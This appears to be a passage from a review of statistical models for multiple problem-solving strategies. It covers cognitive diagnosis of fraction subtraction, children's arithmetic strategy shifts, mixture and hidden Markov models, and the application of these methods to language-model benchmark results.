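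De la Torre and Douglas treat the 15-point difference in BIC as strong evidence for the single-strategy model. However, nearly all of it is the penalty for two extra parameters, which is 2 × log 2144, or 15.3 points, with 2,144 students. Before the penalty, the fit of the two DINA models differs by no more than a tenth of a point. The answers can therefore be explained without a second strategy, but they aren't evidence against one. Another criterion, the DIC, favors one strategy by about 2,500 points, but the version they used takes each student's unobserved skills into account, which probably puts a model with seven skills at a disadvantage against one with five.

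One reason for the equal fit may be that few students have the skills for only one strategy. The researchers linked all seven skills to a single general ability, and the estimated link was strong. A student one standard deviation below average has less than a 1 percent chance of being able to borrow, and likewise for converting mixed numbers. For a student one standard deviation above average, the chances are 96 percent for borrowing and 94 percent for converting. These estimates imply that only about 6 percent of students can convert mixed numbers but not borrow. That figure depends on assuming a single ability, which makes such students rare whenever the link is strong. De la Torre and Douglas suggest two other explanations: one strategy may dominate, or giving both strategies the same slip and guessing probabilities may be too restrictive.

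Adding the second strategy, converting, to the model made a clear difference on only one item, 2 − 1/3, whose estimated guessing probability fell from 0.17 to 0.06. Some of the students who seemed to guess may therefore have converted. But de la Torre and Douglas point out that the Q-matrix for borrowing may instead list a skill this item doesn't need.

### When the model leaves out a strategy

De la Torre and Douglas simulated data sets in which 2,000 people answered 20 items and could solve each item by either of two strategies. They then fitted the single-strategy model to see what happens when an analyst overlooks the second strategy.

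The model overestimated many guessing probabilities because it attributed success by the second strategy to guessing. It also overestimated how many students had the skills used only in the first strategy. In the fraction test, this would mean crediting some students with borrowing when they had converted instead, and a teacher relying on the results might skip a lesson they needed. Estimates of general ability were nearly as accurate as under the correct model, correlating 0.70 with the true values compared with 0.72, so an analyst who looked only at overall ability would see little evidence of these errors.

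The opposite mistake, allowing two strategies when the simulated people had only one, did less damage. The model overestimated a few slip probabilities but correctly estimated that the unused skills were very rare. If the test is long enough to support the extra skills, including a doubtful strategy seems safer than leaving out a real one.

Huo and de la Torre (2014), in *Estimating a cognitive diagnostic model for multiple strategies via the EM algorithm*, adapted the EM algorithm to the multiple-strategy model and dropped the assumption of a single general ability. They instead estimated the share of students with each combination of skills, which can show whether many students have the skills for only one strategy. They also simulated how choosing the wrong number of strategies affects the estimates at different sample sizes and test lengths.

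### Finding out which strategy a student used

The multiple-strategy DINA model doesn't estimate which strategy a student used. A student with all five skills for borrowing has an η of 1 on every item, and so does a student with all five for converting. Since s and g are the same for both strategies, the two students have the same probability of giving any pattern of answers, and so the same expected score. The model can't distinguish them, although they solve the problems differently.

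De la Torre and Douglas recommend checking beforehand which skill profiles would produce identical answers if nobody slipped or guessed. With their two Q-matrices, the 128 possible profiles of seven skills fall into 23 distinguishable groups. Seven of the profiles are in the same group because each allows a student to solve every problem.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Multiple Strategic Problem Solving Behaviors in Educational Psychology Research*, give each strategy its own slip and guessing probabilities on every item, and estimate which strategy each student used. For two strategies, the formula is

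P(correct) = π₁ × P(correct by strategy 1) + π₂ × P(correct by strategy 2)

where π₁ and π₂ are the shares of students using each strategy. Students who have all the skills for both can now differ in their expected answers, because an item may invite more slips under one strategy than under the other. De la Torre and Douglas had considered a similar model but did not fit it, because they hadn't established that its parameters were identifiable.

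The extra probabilities are hard to estimate. In a simulation with 500 people and 20 items, Zhang, Lu and colleagues set every guessing probability to 0.10. The estimates were too high by 0.05 to 0.11 on average, so some were about twice the true value. The errors shrank with larger samples, and even with 500 people the model classified students' skills well.

*Cognitive diagnosis models for multiple strategies* (Ma and Guo, 2019) presents a more general model. A strategy can require all of its skills or any one of them, or each skill can add to the chance of success. The analyst also chooses a rule for how students select a strategy. If a student would succeed on an item with probability 0.9 by one strategy and 0.3 by the other, then under "maximizing" the student always uses the better one and succeeds with probability 0.9. Under "probability matching", the student uses each strategy in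 proportion to its chance of success, which means 75 and 25 percent of the time, and succeeds with probability 0.75 overall. "Over-matching" falls between these two rules.

The software for this model, which Ma describes in *GMSCDM*, reports the probability that students with a given skill profile use each strategy on each item. These probabilities depend on the selection rule the analyst assumes, so they are weaker evidence of strategy use than a record of the steps students took. A longitudinal model in *Modeling Multiple Problem-Solving Strategies and Strategy Shift in Cognitive Diagnosis for Growth* also separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out, and allows for changes in strategy over time.

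### Students who got everything wrong

In 2011, Lawrence DeCarlo criticised DINA analyses of these data because they often classified students who had answered every item incorrectly as having most of the skills. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification* (Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying, 2013) explains how this happens, using all 20 items and an earlier Q-matrix with eight skills.

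In that Q-matrix, every item except 3 7/8 − 2 requires subtracting numerators. Students who lack this skill should fail the other 19 items whatever else they can do, so their wrong answers show almost nothing about their other skills. The 256 possible profiles fall into 58 distinguishable groups, two of which contain 64 profiles each. Within a group, the relative probabilities of the profiles depend entirely on the model's assumptions or on the estimation program's starting values.

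The table shows the estimated probability that a student with no right answers has each skill, under three assumptions about how skills are related in the population.

| Skill | No restriction | Skills unrelated | Skills linked to one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a whole number to a fraction | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Separate a whole number from a fraction | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| Simplify before subtracting | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
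| Find a common denominator | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Borrow from the whole number | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Column borrowing | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Subtract numerators | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reduce the answer | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

Without restrictions, another run of the program could produce different numbers. If the model treats skills as unrelated, students who can't subtract numerators appear as likely as anyone else to have skills that the test measures only in combination with subtracting numerators. Linking the skills to one ability gives more believable results, but mainly because the model then assumes that students who lack one skill tend to lack the others.

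Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying propose leaving a student unclassified on a skill when the answers aren't enough to tell whether the student has it. For each student, they calculate the lowest and highest probabilities of having the skill, given the data, and classify the student only if both are on the same side of 0.5. In a simulation with six items and three skills, the usual DINA analysis misclassified between 19 and 44 percent of people on the third skill, depending on the starting values. Their method misclassified 4 percent but left 56 percent unclassified. On the fraction test, they estimate that the answers are enough to tell whether a student simplifies before subtracting for only 48 percent of students.

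The two-strategy model has the same weakness. Both strategies require basic subtraction on 14 of the 15 items, so wrong answers from a student who lacks that skill give little information about whether the student can borrow or convert.

It is unclear whether partial-mastery models, which let students have a skill to some degree, would do better on these data. The identifiability theorem that Wu and colleagues proved in 2026 requires at least two single-skill items for every skill and a third for one of them. Eight skills would therefore need at least 17 such items, but the test has only three: 6/7 − 4/7, 2/3 − 2/3 and 3 7/8 − 2. A partial-mastery model could still be identifiable on this test, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. The ordinary DINA model with these eight skills is not identifiable unless the analyst restricts how common each profile can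 be. Gu and Xu proved that the unrestricted model needs a single-skill item for every skill to be identifiable, and six of the eight skills have none.

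## When one person changes strategy: children's arithmetic and models of switching

The two-strategy fraction model lets a student borrow on one problem and convert on the next, but the test recorded only answers, so nobody knows how often students did this. Siegler, who designed the balance-scale items, had better evidence of switching in simple addition. In a study published in 1987, he timed the answers of children from kindergarten to second grade and asked them how they had solved each problem.

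Psychologists had by then largely agreed that first and second graders added by counting up from the larger number. To add 3 and 6, a child would start at 6 and count "7, 8, 9". Psychologists called this the min strategy because the number of counts equals the smaller (minimum) of the two numbers. Groen (1967), in *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, had set out precise counting models for first graders. Later studies in Europe and North America found that solution times rose linearly with the smaller number, as expected if children used the min strategy.

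### How averaging hid the other strategies

When Siegler averaged the children's times over all trials, the averages fell on the same straight line. But *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) reports that the children said they had used the min strategy on only 36 percent of trials. They also described four other approaches, including counting from one, retrieving the answer from memory, and decomposition, such as turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. Most children reported at least three approaches. *Modeling Student Strategy Usage with Mixed Membership Models* (Galyardt, 2012) cites the same study as showing that 99 percent of students use more than one.

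The solution times supported what the children said. The smaller number explained 86 percent of the variance in times when children reported the min strategy, more than in earlier studies, but less than 40 percent whenever they reported anything else.

A made-up example shows how one strategy can seem to account for every answer. Suppose children count on 36 percent of trials, taking one second to start and one more for each count. On the other trials they take two seconds, whatever the numbers are. The average time in seconds is then 1.64 + 0.36 × the smaller number, which is a straight line. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that children always count, at nearly three counts per second, when they actually count on about a third of trials, at one count per second.

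Averaging across strategies can also hide a regularity. Response times often follow a power law of practice, under which each doubling of practice shortens them by the same proportion. *Bending the Power Law* (Rickard, 1997) describes experiments in which people practiced artificial arithmetic problems until they remembered the answers, which took about 60 exposures to each problem. The power law did not fit the data as a whole, but it did fit the data within each strategy.

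### Overlapping waves

Researchers used to describe the development of arithmetic as a staircase (Siegler, 2003, *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*). Children would count from one when they started school, move on to counting from the larger number during first grade, and retrieve answers from memory by third or fourth grade. Siegler's alternative is the overlapping-waves model (illustrated in Macmillan's *The overlapping-waves model*), in which a child uses several strategies at any age. With experience, the child uses the more advanced strategies more often and also discovers new ones. Early in first grade, a child may sometimes count from one and sometimes retrieve the answer to the same problem. Both children and adults go on using slower and less accurate strategies long after they have learned better ones.

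Siegler and his colleagues used a computer simulation to model how children choose a strategy. Each strategy has a strength that depends on how fast and accurate it has been, both in general and on the problem at hand, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total strength. If the program chooses retrieval, it draws an answer in proportion to how strongly the problem is linked to each possible answer. For 2 + 1, the answer 3 has 80 percent of the total link strength, so the program draws it 80 percent of the time. It gives the answer only if the link is stronger than a confidence threshold, and otherwise chooses a strategy again. Giving an answer strengthens its link to the problem, so after enough accurate counting, the program can retrieve the answer instead.

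Like the simulation, young children use the min strategy much more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5. It takes a tenth as many counts as counting from one on 9 + 1 but half as many on 5 + 5, and each count is harder when a child starts from a number other than one. This complicates the use of models that sort people into strategy classes, because the strategy depends on the combination of child and problem.

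Siegler and Eric Jenkins also tried to observe children as they discovered the min strategy. They gave seven addition problems a day, for about 30 sessions, to nine 4- and 5-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing it. Seven of the nine discovered it. Introducing problems like 24 + 3, which are tedious to solve by counting from one, raised the min strategy's share of all counting trials from 15 to 65 percent within two sessions. Some children didn't notice they were doing anything new. They said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number, so even a report made right after the problem can be wrong.

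Written work leaves a record that doesn't depend on what pupils notice or remember. Marian Hickendorff and colleagues used it to classify sixth graders' solutions to division problems from Dutch national assessments in 1997 and 2004. Between the two assessments, pupils moved from traditional long division towards answering without written working, which was less accurate. Because the researchers had classified the strategy behind each answer, they could use it in an item response model to predict whether the answer was right, and didn't have to infer the strategy from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

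A blank page shows at most that the pupil worked mentally, which can be done in many ways. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found that third and fifth graders used nine strategies for problems such as 34 + 68. Individual fifth graders used more of these strategies than individual third graders.

### Do adults switch or stay consistent?

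Adults seem to change strategy during reasoning tests too. Gonthier and Roulin (2020), in *Intraindividual strategy shifts in Raven's matrices*, tested two samples of 100 people. As the items got harder, participants moved from constructive matching (building the answer first) towards response elimination. Only people with both a high working memory capacity and a liking for effortful thinking kept using constructive matching in the later part of the test. Niebaum and Munakata, in *Matrix Completion Strategies Across Development*, suggest that people might shift because constructive matching loads working memory more than elimination does, and the load grows as the items get harder.

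Gonthier and Roulin report that variation in strategy use predicted 78 percent of the differences in accuracy between items. Raven's items get steadily harder, so anything else that changes steadily during the test will also predict accuracy, which makes this limited evidence that strategy determines success. Von Gugelberg's eye-movement results only partly fit a shift away from constructive matching on harder items. People looked at the answer options sooner on those items, but their other eye movements pointed towards constructive matching.

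By contrast, Raden and Jarosz (2019), in *Working memory, strategy, and distraction on gF tasks*, found that people were highly consistent in their choice of strategy. They tracked eye movements on Raven's matrices and figural analogies, and people who favored a strategy on one test tended to favor it on the other, whatever their working memory capacity.

These findings can both be right. Suppose one person uses constructive matching on 90 percent of easy items and 60 percent of hard ones, and another uses it on 50 and 20 percent. Both use it much less on hard items, but the first uses it more than the second at both levels of difficulty. They would look consistent if a study compared people across two tests, and flexible if it compared easy items with hard ones. Raden and Jarosz also found some dependence on the situation. People with high working memory capacity used constructive matching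 more, and how much more depended on the order of the two tests. People who relied on elimination were more easily distracted by tempting wrong options, except on items where everyone needed the options to answer.

Nazareth and colleagues tried to measure strategy flexibility in mental rotation directly. They turned each student's eye movements over 40 problems into a sequence, recording what share of the looks at a problem fell on one figure before the eyes moved to the other. An algorithm searched for changepoints, where the average or variability of this measure shifted. It found an average of four per student, with a range of 0 to 13. Students with more changepoints scored higher (a correlation of 0.50), which the researchers took as evidence that flexibility helps.

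Flexibility may not be the reason flexible people do better. A few students had fewer than 50 fixations while one had 970, and a longer record gives the algorithm more chances to find a change. Scores also didn't improve when students switched. They got 74 percent right on problems where a change occurred and 72 percent on the next problem, compared with an overall average of about 74 percent. Perhaps they switched when problems were hard and would have done worse otherwise. Nazareth and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of switching from that of the particular problem.

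### What differences between people can't show

The psychologist Peter Molenaar has argued that we should expect this kind of gap. Results about differences between people apply to processes within a person only under strict conditions, which he took from the theory of ergodic processes in physics. Everyone must follow the same process, and its statistical properties must not change over time. Differences in strategy violate the first condition, and learning violates the second.

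Two invented children illustrate the problem.

| | Problems solved by counting | Correct when counting | Correct when retrieving | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 80% | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| Noah | 20% | 95% | 85% | 87% |

Both children do better when they count, but the child who counts more has the lower score. Comparing the two children therefore makes counting look like the worse strategy, yet a teacher who told Mia to count less would lower her score.

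Averages can also show a pattern that no individual follows. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a chapter on fitting models to data, reports a simulation of 100 learners over 120 trials. Each learner performed at chance until a sudden insight, then improved at a steady rate. Because the insights came at very different times, the average curve rose smoothly from the first trial.

Latent class models can also miss strategies that everybody uses. Suppose children who count get 24 + 3 right with probability 0.9 and 25 + 25 right with probability 0.3, and the probabilities are reversed for children who retrieve the answer. The table shows what happens in three populations.

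| How children choose | 24 + 3 right | 25 + 25 right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always count, half always retrieve | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| Every child chooses at random on each problem | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Every child uses the better strategy on each problem | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Only the population with fixed strategies shows dependence between the two answers. In the others, the share who get both right is what independent answers would give (0.6 × 0.6 and 0.9 × 0.9), so a latent class analysis would need just one class. Finding a single class therefore doesn't show that people use a single strategy.

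### An extra class for people who choose

The easiest way to allow switching in a mixture model is to add the extra class that Mislevy and Verhelst proposed, for people who use whichever strategy suits the item. Suppose that half the people who take their three-item rotation test always turn the object, a quarter always compare features and a quarter choose the better strategy for each item, with the same spread of ability in each group. The response pattern that most strongly suggests a chooser is then missing only the middle item, which is the hardest one for choosers. The probability that someone with this pattern is a chooser is still only 0.49, compared with 0.44 for someone with a perfect score.

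A longer test would help, but this class covers only one way of switching. With two strategies and 20 items, there are over a million possible patterns of strategy use. The analyst has to pick a few based on theory, and people who choose strategies poorly, or who try a new one halfway through, won't fit any of those patterns.

### Mixtures at the level of single answers

Other models let the strategy vary from one answer to the next. Galyardt proposes mixed membership models, in which each person has their own mix of strategies, such as 70 percent counting and 30 percent retrieval, and draws from it on every problem. The probability of an answer x given in time t is

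P(x, t) = g × P(x, t by counting) + (1 − g) × P(x, t by retrieval)

where g is that person's share of counting. If g is 0 or 1 for everybody, this becomes an ordinary model with one strategy per person.

The model uses response times because right and wrong answers alone can't always separate the strategies. If everyone had the same g, an equal mixture of success probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 would be indistinguishable from a single probability of 0.6, however much data there was. When g differs between people, right and wrong answers carry some information, because people who count more will do relatively well on the problems that suit counting. But this information is about a person's mix of strategies, and a single right answer is weak evidence of how the person reached it.

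Response times can be more informative, but only on problems where the two strategies take clearly different times. Suppose retrieval takes 2 seconds on average and counting takes 1 second plus 1 second per count, each with a standard deviation of 1 second, and the two strategies are equally common. A child who answers 8 + 5 in 5.5 seconds has almost certainly counted (probability above 0.99). If the same child answers 8 + 2 in 2.6 seconds, the probability of counting is only 0.52, because that time is about halfway between the averages for retrieval (2 seconds) and counting (3 seconds).

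A researcher using such a model needs a separate time for every answer and a theory of how long each strategy takes on each item. The model must also allow for differences in speed between people, or it will classify slow retrievers as counters. Hesitating or checking an answer also takes time. The safest design would include trials where the researcher knows the strategy, from instructions or visible counting, and use those trials to estimate the time distributions.

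### Strategies that last for several items

A model that draws a new strategy for every answer ignores the order of the problems. A child who discovers the min strategy on problem 12 is more likely to use it on problem 13 than on problem 11. Hidden Markov models can represent this. They treat the strategy a person uses on each item as an unobserved state, with some probability of staying in that state or moving to another on the next item. Each state has its own probabilities of success and, if the researcher recorded them, its own distribution of response times or eye movements.

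Suppose a child has probably been counting, and the probability that they retrieved the last answer is only 0.10. The child keeps the same strategy from one problem to the next with probability 0.9. They now get three problems like 25 + 25 right, which have a success rate of 0.9 by retrieval and 0.3 by counting. The probability that the child retrieved the answer rises to 0.40 after the first success, 0.68 after the second and 0.85 after the third. Under a model with one fixed strategy per child, it would reach only 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, because the same strategy must also account for all the child's earlier answers.

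The hidden Markov model becomes a latent class model if the probability of staying with the same strategy is 1, and a mixture at the level of single answers if the next strategy doesn't depend on the current one. A researcher can therefore fit all three models and compare them. The test has to be long enough, because with a staying probability of 0.9 a person switches only about twice in 20 items. The items also have to be in a known order, preferably a different one for different people. When every item is harder than the last, as in Raven's matrices, a change of strategy over time looks the same as a reaction to difficulty.

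In the basic model, switching depends only on the current strategy, which fits Siegler's findings badly. Children choose a strategy according to the problem, so the switching probabilities should depend on the problem too, and estimating them then takes more data. The changepoint method that Nazareth and colleagues used doesn't require a list of strategies in advance, but it doesn't show which strategy a person changed to or whether they later returned to an earlier one.

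### Several routes to one answer

People may also try more than one strategy on the same item. This changes the item's response curve, which shows how the probability of success rises with ability. The Rasch curve is symmetric, so the chance of failure two units of ability above the item's difficulty is the same as the chance of success two units below it (0.12).

Now suppose an item has two routes, each following the same Rasch curve, and a person who fails by one tries the other. If failing by one route says nothing about success by the other among people of equal ability, then

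P(correct) = 1 − (1 − p)²

where p is the chance of success by a single route. The curve now passes 0.5 at an ability 0.88 units below the item's difficulty. Two units above that point, the chance of failure is 0.06, but two units below it, the chance of success is 0.10. The curve approaches certainty faster than it approaches zero.

With very many routes, each unlikely to work by itself, the curve approaches the complementary log-log formula:

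P(correct) = 1 − exp(−exp(θ − b))

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models*, build a mixture model on this curve. They consider the curve plausible for multiple-choice mathematics items that people can solve in various ways. They also warn that if the true curves are asymmetric and the analyst fits symmetric ones, the misfit can look like a difference between groups. So if everyone tries several strategies on each item, a standard mixture model might divide them into classes. Wallin and Huang fitted their model to two educational test datasets. In one, the classes differed in both ability and item difficulty. In the other, they differed substantially in ability, with little sign that items worked differently between classes.

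However, an asymmetric curve is poor evidence of multiple strategies. Lucky guessing is a second route, with the same chance of success, c, at every ability. Replacing one of the two factors (1 − p) with (1 − c) gives 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c), which is the three-parameter model. A symmetric curve doesn't rule out several strategies either. If people choose between two Rasch routes with equal probability and use only that one on the item, the curve is symmetric even when one route is much harder than the other.

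The differences between these curves are also small, and they are clearest among test-takers who are far too weak or far too strong for an item. An analyst needs many such people to estimate the shape of the item's curve, but most test designers try to match the difficulty of the items to the ability of the people taking them.

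## Fitting these models to the answers of language models

A language model's results on a benchmark have the same form as a pupil's results on a test. A benchmark is a collection of questions with known answers, and evaluators score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The results of many language models make a table with one row per language model and one column per question, and psychometricians can fit any of their usual models to it. The company Hugging Face has published such results on its Open LLM Leaderboard for thousands of open-weight language models, which anyone can download and modify. Several studies below use these data, so many of their language models are several generations old.

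Hofmann and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model, which gives each language model a single ability, to data of this kind. More recent studies try to identify the individual strengths of language models with similar scores.

### Skill profiles

Four studies used cognitive diagnosis, but only one fitted the DINA model itself. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on accounting and finance questions in Chinese. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) analyzed the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also studied mathematics, and *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined five benchmarks.

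| Study | Language models | Items | Skills | Source of the Q-matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | Three finance experts |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | Clusters of similar problems, adjusted to fit the answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 | Three benchmarks | 35 | A language model, with expert checks |
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | A language model's labels, merged into clusters |

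In the finance study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ByteDance's Doubao both got 84 percent right, but Gemini did better on topics such as leases and Doubao on investment and financing decisions. These profiles are rough because each concept had only three questions. In the main check, Kuang and colleagues looked at two concepts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to lack. It had missed all six questions on them, and five auditing experts mostly agreed on which concept each question tested. The experts' agreement supports the concept labels, but counting wrong answers would have given the same diagnosis. The method also credited GLM4 with more concepts than Doubao (40 compared with 34), although GLM4 got only 63 percent right.

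Liu and colleagues had far more data. Yuqi Gu, who had helped prove when the DINA model is identifiable, worked with coauthors to group problems by the similarity of their text and solutions. They treated each group as a skill. The fitting program could then change the Q-matrix to fit the answers better. For example, it added "solve equations" to a problem about the shortest distance from a point to a curve, which does involve solving an equation.

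In the fitted model, a language model with every skill an item requires still answers it correctly only about half the time, compared with 15 percent for one that lacks at least one of those skills. The 28 skills therefore leave out much of what makes these problems hard. Ranking language models by the average of their estimated skills also gives almost the same order as ranking them by score (a correlation of 0.96). The individual skills may still be informative. In a simulation of 3,000 respondents answering 1,000 items that drew on 30 skills, with items about as noisy as the real ones, the program correctly estimated 98 percent of the individual skills and the whole profile for 61 percent of respondents. However, the simulated answers followed the DINA model, which real answers may not do.

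Arda and colleagues ran the most thorough checks. Their estimates barely changed when they retrained the model. Three people with engineering degrees accepted 84 percent of a sample of 780 matches between skills and questions, but they did not look for missing skills. The labels also depended heavily on whether the labelling language model saw the solution. Agreement between labels made with and without the solution was 0.37, compared with 0.73 between two runs without it. As with fraction subtraction, the skills an item needs depend on how one solves it.

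The profiles predicted accuracy on new items that used the same skills, with an average correlation of 0.73. The researchers controlled for other information about each language model to see how much of this predictive power came from the skills.

| Controlling for | Remaining correlation | After shuffling which items use which skill |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.14 | −0.02 |
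| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.02 | Not reported |

The researchers thus learned almost nothing from the named skills that they couldn't have learned from a list of subtask scores. Still, using the profiles to choose a language model for each question got 66 percent of new questions right, compared with 62 percent for always using the best single language model. But when the researchers left two benchmarks out of the training data, the predictions for those benchmarks were no better than chance.

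Zhang and colleagues report better predictions, with AUCs mostly around 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a prediction based on overall accuracy. AUC is the probability that the method rates an item a language model got right above one it got wrong, and 0.5 is chance. However, that baseline gives every new item the same chance of success, so it could only score 0.5. A fairer baseline would account for some skills being harder for every language model. In the study by Arda and colleagues, giving 200 new language models the same average profile produced an AUC of 0.68, and using each one's own 7,618 answers raised it only to 0.69.

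### A map of 1,348 language models

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, did without a list of skills. They used a latent space item response model, which places language models and items on one two-dimensional map:

P(correct) = exp(θ − b − d) / (1 + exp(θ − b − d))

Here d is the distance on the map between the language model and the item, and the other terms are those of the Rasch model. If ability exceeds difficulty by 2, the chance of success is 0.73 at a distance of 1 and 0.27 at a distance of 3. Two language models with the same ability can therefore do well on different items, as in a mixture model, but the analyst doesn't have to divide them into classes.

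The data were the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, most with 250 items. Two language models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, got almost the same number of items right (3,743 and 3,736), but OpenBuddy did better at putting adjectives in the right order and Smaug at logical deduction with three objects.

In a task about following directions, Luo and colleagues found that the items formed two separate groups on the map, one with all 145 items whose correct answer was "No" and another with all 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". This pattern is less interesting than the difference in strategies that a psychologist might infer from such a reversal.

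The pattern was extreme in Web of Lies, a task about working out who is telling the truth.

| Language model | Right when the answer is "Yes" | Right when the answer is "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 | 122 of 250 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 | 128 of 250 |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 | 229 of 250 |

BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma have nearly equal scores but share no right answers. The data record only whether each answer was right, but almost certainly one model always chose "Yes" and the other always chose "No". A mixture Rasch model fitted to many language models like these two would find two classes with opposite item difficulties. An analyst who didn't check the answer key could easily conclude that the classes reason about liars in different ways.

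To measure the pattern across tasks, the researchers counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors from the same task had the same correct answer as the item. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means all ten did, the result was 0.96 for Yes/No items, 0.89 for True/False items and 0.37 for items with lettered options.

Even the letter of the correct answer, which has a weaker effect, can reverse which model scores higher. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral got 109 and 113 of 250 items right in a task about humorous misspellings of names. The first version scored about 30 percentage points higher than the second when the correct answer was A, but about 35 points lower when it was C.

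Part of the pattern comes from how evaluators score answers. They often take the option the language model gives the highest probability as its answer, instead of letting it write one. They can compare the probabilities of the options' full text or just their letters. Luo and colleagues tried both with the same prompts, using 2,399 items from four benchmarks. Scoring letters made the grouping by correct answer stronger, by 0.06 with 17 language models and 0.09 with 18. When they changed which letter went with which option, the language models chose the same option 57 percent of the time and the same letter only 19 percent. Most choices therefore didn't come from a habit of picking one letter, although some could have come from a habit of picking one position, since the options stayed in the same order.

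### Correcting for the answer key

Luo and colleagues then added a term for how much better or worse each language model does when a particular answer is correct. Leaving this estimated effect out of the scores changed some rankings a lot. A small Phi-3 model with 3,253 right answers fell from 396th to 814th, while a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 3,239 rose from 344th to 97th.

It is doubtful that the new ranks are more accurate. When the researchers let the answer effects differ between tasks, Phi ranked 615th and DeepSeek 229th. In the experiment with four benchmarks, correcting the letter-scored results lowered the correlation between their ranking and the text-scored ranking from 0.98 to 0.88.

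Phi and DeepSeek differ on 2,158 items, or 37 percent of the total. This is weak evidence that they work differently, because two respondents who each get 56 percent right would differ on 49 percent of the items if their answers were unrelated. Better evidence comes from a separate analysis of 100 language models, in which the map still improved predictions of withheld answers after the researchers had accounted for tasks and correct answers. This suggests that the models also differ in some other way, which the analysis doesn't identify.

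A difference in profile can therefore come from a preference for one answer, from the scoring method, or from knowledge (as in Rost's physics test), even when the reasoning is the same.

### Many respondents, few families

None of these studies fits a mixture item response model. The two largest data sets are nominally large enough to fit one, since each has more than the 2,000 respondents that Sen and Cohen recommend. But mixture models also assume that respondents are independent, and most language models on the leaderboard are modified copies of a few originals.

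Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, counted the copies in a sample of 1,000 language models. They found 869 distinct models, which came from 50 combinations of original family and size. Copies make false classes more likely, as larger samples do. If each of 600 language models appeared five times, BIC would be calculated as if there were 3,000 separate respondents, although the copies add no information.

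Paquin and Jain consider the copies harmless for estimating item difficulty. They randomly split the 1,000 language models into halves, and the difficulties from the two halves correlated at 0.99. However, both halves contained members of the same families, so the correlation doesn't show that the difficulties would be the same for a new family.

Analysts can partly fix the problem by removing duplicates and checking whether a class found in some families also appears in others. They could also build the families into the statistical model, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Latency-Response Theory Model*. Shared training data are harder to correct for, because two unrelated families may have learned from the same web pages, including pages with benchmark answers.

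MMLU's 14,042 questions aren't independent. They come from 57 subjects, and Paquin and Jain estimate that the effective number of items is closer to 57. The classes found by a mixture model could reflect differences in subject knowledge rather than strategy.

### One strategy, human skills

Most mixture models assume that each respondent uses one strategy throughout. Nothing in these data supports that assumption for language models, and it can't be tested with only one right or wrong answer per item. Some of the reasons people switch strategies don't apply here, though, because Xu and colleagues sent each question separately. The language models had no memory of earlier questions, so they couldn't learn or tire during the test. They could still use different strategies on different items, but not because of the order of the items.

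The assumption that skills defined for people also suit language models is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues based their list on school curricula and Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals for students. In the study by Arda and colleagues, annotators judged whether a question required a skill, presumably by thinking about how a person would answer it. A language model that has memorized the answer, or always outputs "Yes", needs none of the listed skills.

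A tendency to say "Yes" also violates these diagnostic models' assumption that more of a skill never lowers the chance of success, since it helps on half the items and hurts on the rest. These models therefore have to treat the tendency as noise or attribute it to some other skill.

Mislevy and Verhelst instead started from a theory of what makes items hard under each strategy. Such a theory barely exists for language models. Paquin and Jain tried to predict the difficulty of MMLU items from nine measures of their wording, such as grammatical complexity and word rarity. The measures explained about 3 percent of the variation in difficulty. A neural network given the whole item, including the options, explained 13 percent, about as much as the item's subject alone. Such a theory may be easier to develop for narrower tasks with a clear structure.

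### Reasoning length instead of response time

The time a language model takes to answer depends on the hardware and on how busy it is, so Xu and colleagues used the length of the reasoning it writes before answering. They combined a two-parameter item response model with a formula for length:

log(length) = ω − φτ + random variation

Here ω is how much reasoning an item usually takes, τ is the language model's "speed", and φ is how strongly speed affects length on that item. On all four mathematics benchmarks, more capable language models tended to write more. Using this link between capability and length reduced the average error in predicting answers to new questions from 0.27 to 0.18.

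This method uses length as evidence of ability, not to identify a strategy. On 30 competition problems, one version of Qwen solved 15 and another solved 14 but wrote longer reasoning, and the method ranked the second higher. It also assumes that ability and length are related in the same way for every language model. Xu and colleagues note that some models write at length and still get hard problems wrong, and they suggest mixture modelling as a remedy.

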